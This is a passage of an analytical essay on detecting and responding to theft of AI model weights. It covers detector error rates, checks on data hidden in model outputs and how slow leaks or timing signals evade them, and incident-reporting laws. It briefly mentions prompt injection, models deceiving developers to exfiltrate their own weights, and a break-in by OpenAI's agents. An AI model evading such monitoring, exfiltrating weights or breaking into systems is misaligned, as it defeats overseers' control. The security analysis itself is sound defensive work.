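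The paper divides thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before anybody can intervene, for example when 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so a security team has time to react. A slow theft, at perhaps 1% of the weights a month, would take more than eight years, and the model might be obsolete before the thief had all of it. Slowing thefts by a factor of 200 would stretch a one-hour theft to about eight days and a one-day theft to more than six months.

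However, the replay guarantees only that a server that avoids flags leaks no faster than the ceiling, so a slower leak may not raise an alarm. A clean record therefore shows at most that little has leaked through the model's answers since the checks began.

Even this guarantee depends on parts of the system that the intruder has not reached. The checking server must run as intended and must not leak anything itself. The logs must contain each answer exactly as the customer received it. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the team will check, influence the random numbers, or signal in other ways, such as by varying the delay between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest cutting the checking server off from the network almost entirely, which is practical because the server has little to send. But an intruder able to take over the servers running the model might also reach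 the logs, and a state is the most likely to do both.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

The paper left open how much suspicious output should trigger an alarm. In their 2026 follow-up, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On streams of 250 harmless answers, it gave a false alarm 98% to 100% of the time. It also missed every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed, so against that attacker an alarm would have been evidence that no theft was happening.

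These results also support the 0.01% reading. For the Llama model, a 98% chance of a false alarm implies that about four of the 250 answers contained a dangerous token. Those answers had roughly 52,000 tokens in total, so the rate of dangerous tokens was just under 0.01%. A rate of 1% would have produced about 500.

The follow-up's own test combines evidence from many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

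1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding seldom causes, and 0 otherwise. The term q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The test chooses λ for each new answer using only earlier answers. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the server is honest, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. With another 0.5% allowed for errors in estimating q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

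This test caught every stream from attackers without the seed on all four models in the study. The median alarm came after 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and there were no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. Against them, the study tried twelve combinations of model and leakage rate, and the test caught every stream in three, some streams in another three and none in the other six.

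The missed leaks were slow, carrying at most about 0.05 bits per token. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. Work in 2026 on compressing weights suggests a thief might need to send considerably less data.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, because the harmless streams for each model were reshuffled versions of the same 250 answers. The 1% guarantee also requires the developer to estimate q during a period when it knows the server is clean. If a thief was already leaking data during that period, the test would treat the leak as normal. The developer might also have to estimate q again if the software changes or customers ask different things. Both papers tested models far smaller than frontier models, and they share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, so the follow-up isn't fully independent.

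Neither paper gives a detection rate for weight theft in general, because both cover only data hidden in the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues list other ways for weights to leave, including developers' machines, backup systems and timing signals. If 10% of the risk of theft comes through the answers, a test that catches every such theft, with a yearly false-alarm rate of 1%, has an overall detection rate of 10%. With a 10% prior, an alarm raises the probability of theft to 53%, the same as for the original illustrative detector. A year without an alarm lowers it only to 9.2%, compared with 5.5% for that detector. For the $50 million response, the test would be worth about $1.55 million a year, compared with $7.75 million for the original detector.

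### When the thief's actions reveal the theft

A theft can go unnoticed until the thief uses what it took. In May 2023, according to the security company Duo, a Chinese state-affiliated group called Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at some Microsoft customers. The attack affected more than 20 customers, including the US State Department. The group had stolen a signing key, a secret number used to create the digital passes that let people into their accounts. The State Department found the suspicious activity in its enhanced logs of mailbox access, BTW Media reports.

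A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). By then the theft of the key was beyond doubt, but Microsoft still didn't know how the group had done it, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). The operation may have begun as early as 2021, about two years before anyone discovered it. So a victim who is almost certain of a theft may still not know which defence failed or whether the same route is still open.

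Stolen weights are harder to notice than a stolen key because a thief can run the model entirely on its own machines. To use its stolen key, Storm-0558 had to present forged authentication tokens to Microsoft's systems, which left records that a customer could find.

If the thief does offer the model to the public, the developer can help tell theft from distillation by testing it with the hidden passphrase described earlier. A model that a rival had distilled from ordinary answers would probably not give the telltale reply, because the passphrase would never have come up.

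The right reply doesn't prove theft, since the suspicious service might be forwarding questions to the developer's own API and reselling the answers. The developer can check for this by searching its own logs for the phrase, and the one-in-a-million false-alarm rate used earlier applies only if it has done so. Each test also reveals the phrase to whoever runs the service, so the developer would want several phrases. A failed test is only weak evidence against theft, because further training may have erased the reply.

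If a state keeps its stolen copy private, the developer may never learn of the theft without an intelligence tip. A tip can reveal a theft however it was carried out, but the developer usually can't tell how reliable the tip is. The agency may refuse to name the source, who may be lying or may have confused theft with distillation. Knowing whether the source had seen the files or only heard about them would help. Suppose an agency learns of one theft in five and warns the developer of half of those, for a detection rate of 10%. If false tips arrive in one year out of 50, a tip raises a 10% prior probability of theft to 36%, while a year without one lowers it only to about 9%.

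### Measuring a detector without real thefts

A developer that stages thefts to measure how often its detector catches them is unlikely to stage many. If the detector catches 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%.

With a 10% prior and a yearly false-alarm rate of 5%, that range implies a 38% to 62% probability of theft after an alarm and a 3% to 8% probability after a year without one. The developer in the earlier example should respond if the probability is above 20%, so anywhere in that range it would respond after an alarm and not respond after a year without one.

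The yearly false-alarm rate is harder to establish. If a detector has run for three years without a false alarm, the developer can be 95% confident only that its yearly rate is below 63%. If the rate were 63% and the detection rate were 50%, an alarm would be slightly more likely in a year without a theft than in a year with one. To be equally confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 years without a false alarm. A developer with many similar servers could gather the evidence faster if false alarms on different servers were independent. The guarantee from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues removes the need to wait, provided that its assumptions hold.

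These rates are averages over all alarms, but the security team can look at what caused each one. An unexplained transfer of two terabytes to an unknown server should raise the probability of theft much more than these averages imply, while a transfer that turns out to be a scheduled backup should hardly raise it.

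## Would suspected theft change what governments are told?

Telling a government is probably the easiest response to a suspected theft, and a law may require it even if the developer thinks it isn't worth doing. Such a law has to specify what must have happened, how sure the developer must be and how soon it must report. Lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have set different rules. Under the California and New York laws, a developer could be almost certain that a foreign government had copied its weights and still have no duty to report it.

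### What must have happened

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The clause on weights, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration (copying the weights out) "that results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

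The injury condition excludes nearly every theft a developer is likely to suspect. A state that copies a model and runs it on its own machines injures nobody by doing so. If the state later uses the copy to hurt somebody, the developer would have to learn about the injury and connect it to the theft. Suppose an alarm has raised the probability of theft to 53%, and one stolen copy in fifty has contributed to an injury by then (another invented figure). The probability that a reportable incident has occurred is then about 1%.

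Two of the other three kinds of incident also require harm. The third covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which might include a model smuggling out its own weights, but not a human thief. SB 53 doesn't require any company to promise to report suspected thefts, but large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that made this promise in its framework would have to keep it.

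New York's RAISE Act was broader at first. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it listed theft of weights and unauthorised access to them among its "safety incidents". According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), such an event had to give "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", but the harm did not need to have happened yet. Critical harm meant a disaster with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer might have argued that the theft of an old model did not increase this risk, but it would have struggled to argue the same if a hostile state had obtained its best model.

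That definition never took effect. In March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that brought the Act closer to California's law, and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the clause on weights now has the same injury condition. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. New York therefore requires a fast report on incomplete evidence, but a silent theft will rarely cause the injury that would make it reportable.

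The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not require an injury before stolen weights must be reported. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code lists exfiltration of weights as an example. They must report within five days of becoming aware of their model's involvement, and they need only "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that the model and the breach are connected. This wording fits harms that a model causes better than thefts of the model itself. Read strictly, it means a company need only suspect the connection but must know that a breach occurred. When weights may have been stolen, whether a breach occurred and whether the model was involved are nearly the same question, so an intrusion with an unclear outcome would probably qualify. The Code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that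 they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Two American bills would also drop the injury condition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, as well as their modification or exfiltration. The developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred. Because access alone is enough, a developer whose logs show that an intruder opened the weights file could report it without first determining whether the weights were exfiltrated.

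The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another U.S. House of Representatives bill, is broader. It covers unauthorised access, theft, and attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a "credible prospect" of success. (The clause has the words "of obtaining" but omits what would be obtained.) It also covers "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised". Once a developer knew, or reasonably believed, that one of these had occurred, it would have seven days to report it.

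The alarm discussed earlier raises the probability of theft to 53%. After that alarm, the chance that a reportable event has happened is about 1% under SB 53. It is at least 53% under the FRONTIER Act, which counts unauthorised access even when nothing is stolen. It is close to 100% under a literal reading of the AI Incident Reporting Act, because the alarm is itself evidence of exfiltration.

A literal reading of the bill would produce many notices. The noisy detector from the earlier examples raises an alarm in 32% of years, and only about one alarm in six is real. Ten developers using it would together send the government about three notices a year, but only about one notice every two years would reflect a real theft. The bill requires the Commerce Department to issue guidelines and to minimise ambiguity and undue burden, so the department could decide how strong the evidence must be.

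| Rule | Event involving weights | How sure the developer must be | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access, modification or exfiltration that results in death or bodily injury | It has discovered the incident | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act as signed | Theft or unauthorised access that shows an increased risk of critical harm | Knowledge, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Replaced before it took effect |
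| RAISE Act as amended | As in SB 53 | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | Awareness, or suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" of the model's connection | 5 days | Applies to companies that sign |
| FRONTIER Act | Any unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Bill, not passed |
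| AI Incident Reporting Act | Unauthorised access, theft, credible attempts, or evidence of exfiltration | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Bill, not passed |

Neither bill looked close to passing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was introduced in the House on 23 July and referred to two committees, with no later action. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, is rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and that Trahan may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted the AI Incident Reporting Act in June. The text his office posted left the bill number blank, and the bill doesn't appear to have moved since. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as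 States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Trahan's rewrite, which she outlined on 19 November, would instead let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. If the rewrite keeps the weights clause, either version would require developers in California and New York to report silent thefts, which their states don't require them to do.

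### What counts as a reasonable belief

Neither bill defines "reasonable belief", nor does New York's reporting section. In ordinary legal use, it means a belief that a sensible person would hold given the facts available, which requires more than a hunch but less than proof. New York and the FRONTIER Act start the reporting period when the developer learns facts that would support the belief, so executives can't delay a report by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. SB 53 starts it at discovery, which gives them more room to delay.

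American courts have resisted translating standards similar to this phrase into numbers, such as a probability above 50%. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause, the standard for an arrest, can't be turned into percentages because it depends on all the circumstances.

Weight theft adds a further reason not to base the duty to report on a probability, because the probability of theft would depend on the team's prior. If the legal line were 50%, an alarm from the original detector would oblige a team with a 30% prior to report, while a team with a 1% prior would be exempt because it started out more optimistic. A team with a 60% prior would have to report every year without having learned anything. A rule about learning facts avoids both results, since a general opinion about foreign espionage is not a fact about the developer's own weights. The likelihood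 ratio is closer than the final probability to what such a rule tests. It can't be the whole test, because strong evidence for something very improbable may still leave it improbable.

So an alarm alone may not start the reporting period, even if it makes theft slightly more likely than not. An unexplained two-terabyte transfer to an unknown server, from the account of an engineer who denies making it, almost certainly would. In cases between these two, the developer will usually investigate first. In the earlier example, an inquiry that confirmed the noisy detector's alarm raised the probability of theft from 15.6% to 69%, and the reasonable belief would most naturally date from that confirmation.

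The developer can't investigate indefinitely, though. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used the same phrase and 72-hour deadline in its 2024 proposal for reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. It expected the preliminary analysis to take hours rather than days.

When the facts are ambiguous, the developer has good reason to report. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and the AI Incident Reporting Act up to $2 million. A mistaken report would do the developer much less harm. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it could submit incomplete facts and add to them later, and courts and regulators could not use the report against it except to enforce the reporting duty. A developer with no detector would seldom learn facts that trigger a duty to report, which gives it some incentive not to look for theft.

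### What a government could do with an uncertain notice

A notice that officials merely file has no value as a guide to action, but a government can do things that a company can't.

A government can, for instance, compare the notice with its own intelligence. The tip described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 5 and raised a 10% prior to 36%, while an alarm from the original detector had a ratio of 10 and raised it to 53%. An agency with only the tip and a developer with only the alarm may both hesitate to act. If they combine their evidence, the ratios multiply to 50, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 50 to 9, and the probability of theft is 85%. This assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently. The agency may be unwilling to show the company its tip, so the evidence will often be combined only if the company goes to the government.

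Other developers could also use a warning, because a group that attacks one AI company has reason to attack the rest. The details make it useful because they narrow the search. The traffic monitor described earlier would raise about 10,000 false flags a year across all transfers. But if a notice names a suspicious server and another developer has sent 20 transfers to it, the monitor would wrongly flag only 0.2 of those on average, and that developer can have someone check all 20.

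Investigators can also demand records from the cloud company that rents out the suspicious server, or ask a foreign police force to preserve them, while a developer can only request them. Officials who know which model has probably leaked can warn the people whose systems it might be used to attack, much as the US National Security Agency warned Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, a hacking tool the agency had lost.

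These uses need different degrees of confidence. Searching files that an agency already holds takes little effort and is sensible at 53% confidence, or well below. Publicly accusing a foreign government on the same evidence would be wrong nearly half the time. Recipients can each apply their own threshold if a notice includes the evidence and its uncertainty, but not if it reads only "we have had a theft".

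Most of the bodies that receive reports aren't the ones that could act on them. California's reports go to an emergency-management office, and New York's go to a new office inside its financial regulator. Both offices may pass reports on to other parts of government, but neither has to. The AI Incident Reporting Act is better suited to theft because it lets the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It doesn't mention sharing them with other developers, but it lets agencies use the information to prevent a risk to national security, which could cover a warning. A developer that wants a quick response can also call the FBI.

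Some of the powers Congress is considering would do little against a thief. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, according to BillTrack50. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown. Such orders would bind the company that still has the original but would not stop the thief from running the copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports on another bill, which would create a board to establish the root causes of serious incidents and recommend improvements. Its reviews might well help the next victim, but they would come too late to stop the thief from using the stolen model.

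### OpenAI's breach of 2023

The best-known decision not to notify the government concerned a breach that nobody doubted. Metz (2024) reported in the *New York Times* article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. According to the article, the hacker took details about the company's technology from an employee discussion forum but didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. No theft of weights was reported.

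OpenAI's executives told the staff about the breach in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not regard the breach as a threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way.

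The executives were sure that a theft had occurred but unsure who was behind it. The company's finding of "no known ties" is weak evidence that no state was involved, because a state that hires or impersonates a private hacker will try to hide this from the victim. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or servers. If a report would have cost $100,000 in staff time and lawyers, and government help would have been worth $10 million if a state was involved (both figures are invented), reporting would have been worthwhile at any probability of state involvement above 1%. In that case, believing that the hacker was probably acting alone would not have been enough to justify silence.

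The executives were right under some assumptions. They may have thought the FBI could do nothing useful with a few stolen forum posts, or that news of a report would leak and damage the company. If notifying had cost $2 million, the threshold would have been 20%. The article doesn't include their estimates, and they may never have made any in this form.

A better theft detector would not have changed the decision, because OpenAI already knew that somebody had broken in, but evidence about who it was might have. The newer American clauses on weights would not have forced a report either. Even the FRONTIER Act's clause covers only the weights themselves. The AI Incident Reporting Act defines weights to include other internal artifacts that would let somebody reproduce the model, but a forum discussion would hardly be enough to do that.

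### Why a cheap notice may leave detection little to add

The low cost of notifying the government makes notification attractive, but it also makes it hard to justify a detector by its effect on the decision to notify. Suppose that notification costs $500,000, including the officials' time, and averts $20 million in losses if theft has occurred. Most of that saving would go to people outside the company, so the calculation assumes that the developer counts their losses as its own. The action threshold is 0.5/20, or 2.5%. With a 10% prior, the developer should notify now, for an expected gain of $1.5 million a year. After a year in which the original detector raises no alarm, the probability of theft is still 5.5%, so the developer should notify then too. Because the detector doesn't change the decision, it has no value for this response. It would have to catch about 78% of thefts before a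 year without an alarm could bring the probability below the threshold.

A developer that put the prior probability of theft at 1% would wait for an alarm, which would raise the probability to 9%. The detector would still be worth only about $73,000 a year to that developer.

The weak point in this argument is the $20 million. A developer that notifies a government based on its prior alone can say only that it thinks there is a 10% chance somebody stole its weights this year. It would send the same message whether or not a theft had occurred, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an official's estimate. The message gives an intelligence agency no date to check and other developers no server to look for. An annual briefing on how well the developer protects its weights could still help a government plan, but the developer can give that briefing without a detector.

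Specific evidence therefore raises both the probability of theft and the amount a notice can save. Suppose a vague notice averts only $1 million if theft has occurred, while one with a time, an account and a destination averts $20 million. The threshold for the vague notice is now 50%, so the developer with the 10% prior stays silent by default. If every alarm from the original detector comes with those details, then over 1,000 years the developer sends 50 useful notices, each worth $19.5 million after costs, and 45 mistaken ones that waste $500,000 each, which makes the detector worth about $950,000 a year.

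If the same detector raised alarms without details, it would be worth about $2,500 a year. The probability after an alarm would still be 53%, just above the 50% threshold, but the alarm would have almost no practical effect.

The decoy file described earlier catches only one theft in ten, but it records who opened it and when. If that is enough for the government to act on, the decoy is worth about $190,000 a year for notifying the government, far more than a detector that catches five times as many thefts but records no details about them. A developer that wants to give a government useful information should probably spend first on complete logs that an intruder can't alter, before trying to catch a larger share of thefts.

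## Would suspected theft change deployment safeguards and outside defences?

Neither telling a government nor most of what a developer can do to its own service stops a thief from running the stolen copy. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, and bans customers who misuse it, but a thief with a private copy has no account to ban. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported the accounts of people it caught using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do this partly because Claude runs on systems the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

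Tech Policy Press (2024) lists five ways to contain misuse after release: block users, limit how often they can query the model, disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It notes that these do little or nothing once the weights are public, and they are no more effective against a private stolen copy. A stolen copy keeps its refusal training, but Thiergart points out that a thief can remove it.

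Some responses could still reduce the harm. The figures below are invented and count losses to everyone, including people outside the company. The last two columns assume the 10% prior and the original detector, so the probability of theft is 53% after an alarm and 5.5% after a year without one.

| Response | Cost | Loss averted if theft occurred | Action threshold | Default action | Detector's value per year |
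|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filters on the official service | $6m | $40m | 15% | Wait | $1.4m |
| Earlier replacement of the model | $30m | $40m | 75% | Wait | $0 |
| Early access for defenders | $20m | $400m | 5% | Respond | $0 |
| Emergency repairs on top of early access | $60m | $200m | 30% | Wait | $4.3m |
| Tighter checks on DNA orders | $2m | $10m | 20% | Wait | $0.3m |
| General pandemic preparation | $500m | $20m | None | Wait | $0 |

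### Protecting customers from a thief who studies the copy

Stolen weights can help a thief attack the developer's customers, who still use the official service even though the thief doesn't need it. Many customers let a model read their email, browse websites or run code, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page to hijack a model that reads it. The thief can test these attacks on a private copy, where the developer can't see them, then use the ones that work against customers. Researchers have generally found that having a model's weights makes it easier to develop attacks on its safeguards.

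The developer's best defence is the parts of its system that the thief may not have copied, such as filters, which are often separate models with their own weights. In plans from October 2024, reproduced on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic described one set of filters that would check text as the model produced it and another that would review it afterwards. The company also planned to retrain the filters quickly whenever somebody found a way past them. A developer that suspected theft could retrain its filters before any attack appeared. If the thief might have taken the filters too, the developer would need new ones.

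Stricter filters also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude, wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attempted attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face instead used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to help with the investigation. A developer that tightened its filters after an alarm could obstruct the people best placed to limit the damage. If this obstruction raised the filters' cost from $6 million to $24 million, the action threshold would rise from 15% to 60%, and the alarm would no longer justify the new filters.

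### Replacing or retiring the model

Retiring a stolen model has no effect on the thief's copy. It helps only by moving customers off a model that the thief can study, and new filters provide much of that protection for less. If early retirement cost $500 million in lost sales and prevented $40 million in attacks on customers, it would be a mistake even if the developer were certain of the theft.

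Releasing a nearly finished successor a month early is more plausible. It would cost $30 million and be worthwhile only if the probability of theft were above 75%, so an alarm alone is not enough. If the inquiry described earlier confirmed the alarm, the probability would rise to about 93%, which would justify the early release.

The $40 million estimate may be too high, though. A successor built from the old model could share its weaknesses, and new filters might already have stopped most of the attacks. The averted losses in the table's first two rows largely overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

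Neither response would help if somebody stole an unreleased model, because it has no customers to protect. This case is becoming more relevant. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### If dangerous users already have the model

Suspected theft could also be a reason to loosen safeguards. Refusals and bans inconvenience honest customers, which is worthwhile because these restrictions keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. If those people have a copy without safeguards, the restrictions prevent less harm but inconvenience honest customers just as much.

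How much misuse deployment restrictions still prevent after a theft depends on who has the copy. Suppose the restrictions cost $30 million a year in blocked legitimate work and avert $100 million in harm from misuse. A state that keeps its copy private might account for 5% of that harm. The restrictions would still avert the other $95 million, because criminals and amateurs couldn't use the state's copy. If the thief published the weights and 90% of the dangerous users switched to them, the restrictions would avert only $10 million, less than they cost, and it would make sense to loosen them.

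On these figures, the developer should loosen its restrictions only if the probability of a public leak is above about 78%. If one theft in twenty ends up on a public server, as assumed earlier, that probability is less than 3% after an alarm. A model that appears online and passes the passphrase test would justify loosening the restrictions, but a developer could find such a copy without a detector.

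Even after a public leak, the developer might want to keep some restrictions, because some users who could download the weights would lack the hardware or skill to run them. Monitoring the official service also lets the developer report dangerous users, which it can't do once they leave the service.

The argument for loosening safeguards applies to refusals that keep users from getting dangerous help, but not to filters that protect customers' models from hijacking. Those filters become more useful when an attacker has the weights. After a public leak, a developer could sensibly relax the refusals and strengthen the filters.

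A stolen model adds less harm if the attacker can download an open-weight model that is nearly as useful, so responses aimed at misuse of the stolen copy also prevent less harm. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot describes its open-weight model Kimi K3 as behind the best closed models overall but better than some of them at certain tasks.

### What developers' frameworks commit them to

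Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks specifies a response to stolen weights.

The closest clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case where another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" such a release, it may adjust its own safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

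A thief running a private copy isn't obviously another developer, and the clause would allow little even if it did apply. If rigorous confirmation means 95% confidence, a company with a 10% prior probability of theft would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171, but an alarm from the original detector has a ratio of only 10. The condition about overall risk would also rule out loosening safeguards in response to a state's private copy, since looser safeguards would help criminals. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer, however, would hardly constrain OpenAI if the thief had removed every safeguard.

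The clause covers only reducing protection in response to someone else's model. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. An unresolved alarm might meet that standard, though OpenAI doesn't mention theft there.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers encrypting weights, monitoring access to them and investigating incidents. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report on the model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting that risk no longer holds. Strong evidence of theft could qualify, because that basis includes safeguards that a stolen copy would lack. The framework doesn't specify which safeguards should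 follow the reassessment.

In the same document, OpenAI describes treating models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This works for capabilities because further tests can sometimes show that a model is below the threshold. It would work badly for theft, which a developer can almost never rule out, so the company would respond every year regardless of its detector's results.

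Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices during training.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy promised stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model became capable enough. Theft doesn't make a model more capable, so it would not have triggered those promises. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its public list of changes, through version 3.3 in May 2026, includes no response to stolen weights, though the list may not cover everything in the policy. According to the list, in 2025 the company excluded insiders working for a state from the attackers its main security standard was meant to stop.

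In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards protect society only if other developers adopt them too, and said that its own adoption might depend on theirs. Like OpenAI's clause, this is about rival developers and does not address theft.

### Repairing software before the thief attacks it

The developer's one advantage over the thief outside its own service is that it still has the original model. It can let the owners of important software use the model to look for flaws. Some of these will be flaws the stolen copy would have found, and the thief can't use them once the owners have repaired them.

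Suppose a stolen copy would enable $1 billion in cyberattacks. With early access to the original model, defenders find 80% of the flaws the thief would use, and half of the affected machines are repaired in time. Early access then averts 40% of the damage, or $400 million. If it costs $20 million, it is worth providing when the probability of theft is above 5%. The probability is still above 5% after a year without alarms, so the developer should provide early access even then.

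If only a quarter of the machines receive the repair in time, early access prevents $200 million in losses. The threshold then rises to 10%, equal to the prior, and the detector is worth about $8 million a year. Slow repairs make the detector more valuable even though they make the response less valuable.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced a similar decision with EternalBlue, its tool for breaking into Windows computers. The agency had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. Telling Microsoft would have protected Windows users but deprived the agency of a valuable source of intelligence, so by default it stayed silent. According to a *Washington Post* report in May 2017, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that somebody had stolen the tool.

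The public dates fit that account. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and in January 2017 it offered Windows tools for sale. Microsoft postponed its February security updates and released the fix on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue 31 days later, on 14 April.

There is no public record of how sure the NSA was that EternalBlue had been stolen when it gave the warning. After August 2016 it could hardly doubt that somebody had some of its tools, but it may not have been certain that EternalBlue was among them. Some later accounts refer to a "possible theft". The exact date of the warning isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell how much of the January evidence the agency had by then. The case shows that evidence of theft can overturn a long-standing default, but it doesn't establish that the agency acted on inconclusive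 evidence.

It also shows how much of the benefit can be lost even when a repair exists. On 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft released the repair, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many of their owners hadn't installed the repair.

Stolen weights are harder to neutralise than a tool like EternalBlue, which depended on one flaw that Microsoft could fix. A general model can be used to look for new flaws after defenders have repaired the first ones. Early access therefore gives defenders more time, but the developer may have to keep providing that access.

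### Early access without a suspected theft

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model instead of releasing it to everyone. The company didn't present this as a response to a suspected theft. The decision was justified even without a suspected theft, because other developers were likely to build models with similar skills, and defenders would benefit from finding flaws before attackers had those models.

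OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since made the general case that governments and developers should help defenders repair weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage.

Early access can be justified at a lower probability of theft if it also has benefits that don't depend on theft. If it costs C, brings a benefit of G in any case, and averts a further loss of B if theft has occurred, it is worth providing when the probability of theft exceeds (C − G)/B. With C at $20 million and B at $400 million, a G of $12 million lowers this threshold from 5% to 2%. If G exceeds $20 million, early access is worthwhile even if theft is impossible.

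Anthropic's decision is evidence that at least one developer thought G was large enough. It doesn't prove that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and developers can have other reasons to restrict a release, such as keeping the model from criminals.

Theft could still change how urgently defenders work, because it would end their head start without their knowing. After an alarm, the developer could extend access to many more organisations and pay for engineers to repair the worst flaws within days. Hospitals and utilities might have to take systems offline at inconvenient times. More people would also learn about unrepaired flaws, and some might leak the details. In the table, these emergency repairs cost an extra $60 million and would avert an extra $200 million in losses if the weights had been stolen. They are therefore worthwhile only if the probability of theft is above 30%, so the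 developer would make them after an alarm but not after a silent year.

This is the most valuable of the detector's uses in the table, and it probably matters most for a model that few people can use. Once everyone has access to a model, defenders can use it to search for flaws and need a warning less. While a developer is holding a model back, a thief may be the only outsider who has it. The natural response to a suspected theft is then to give defenders access, but this is riskier than usual if the developer held the model back because it was not yet safe to use.

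### Preparing for biological misuse

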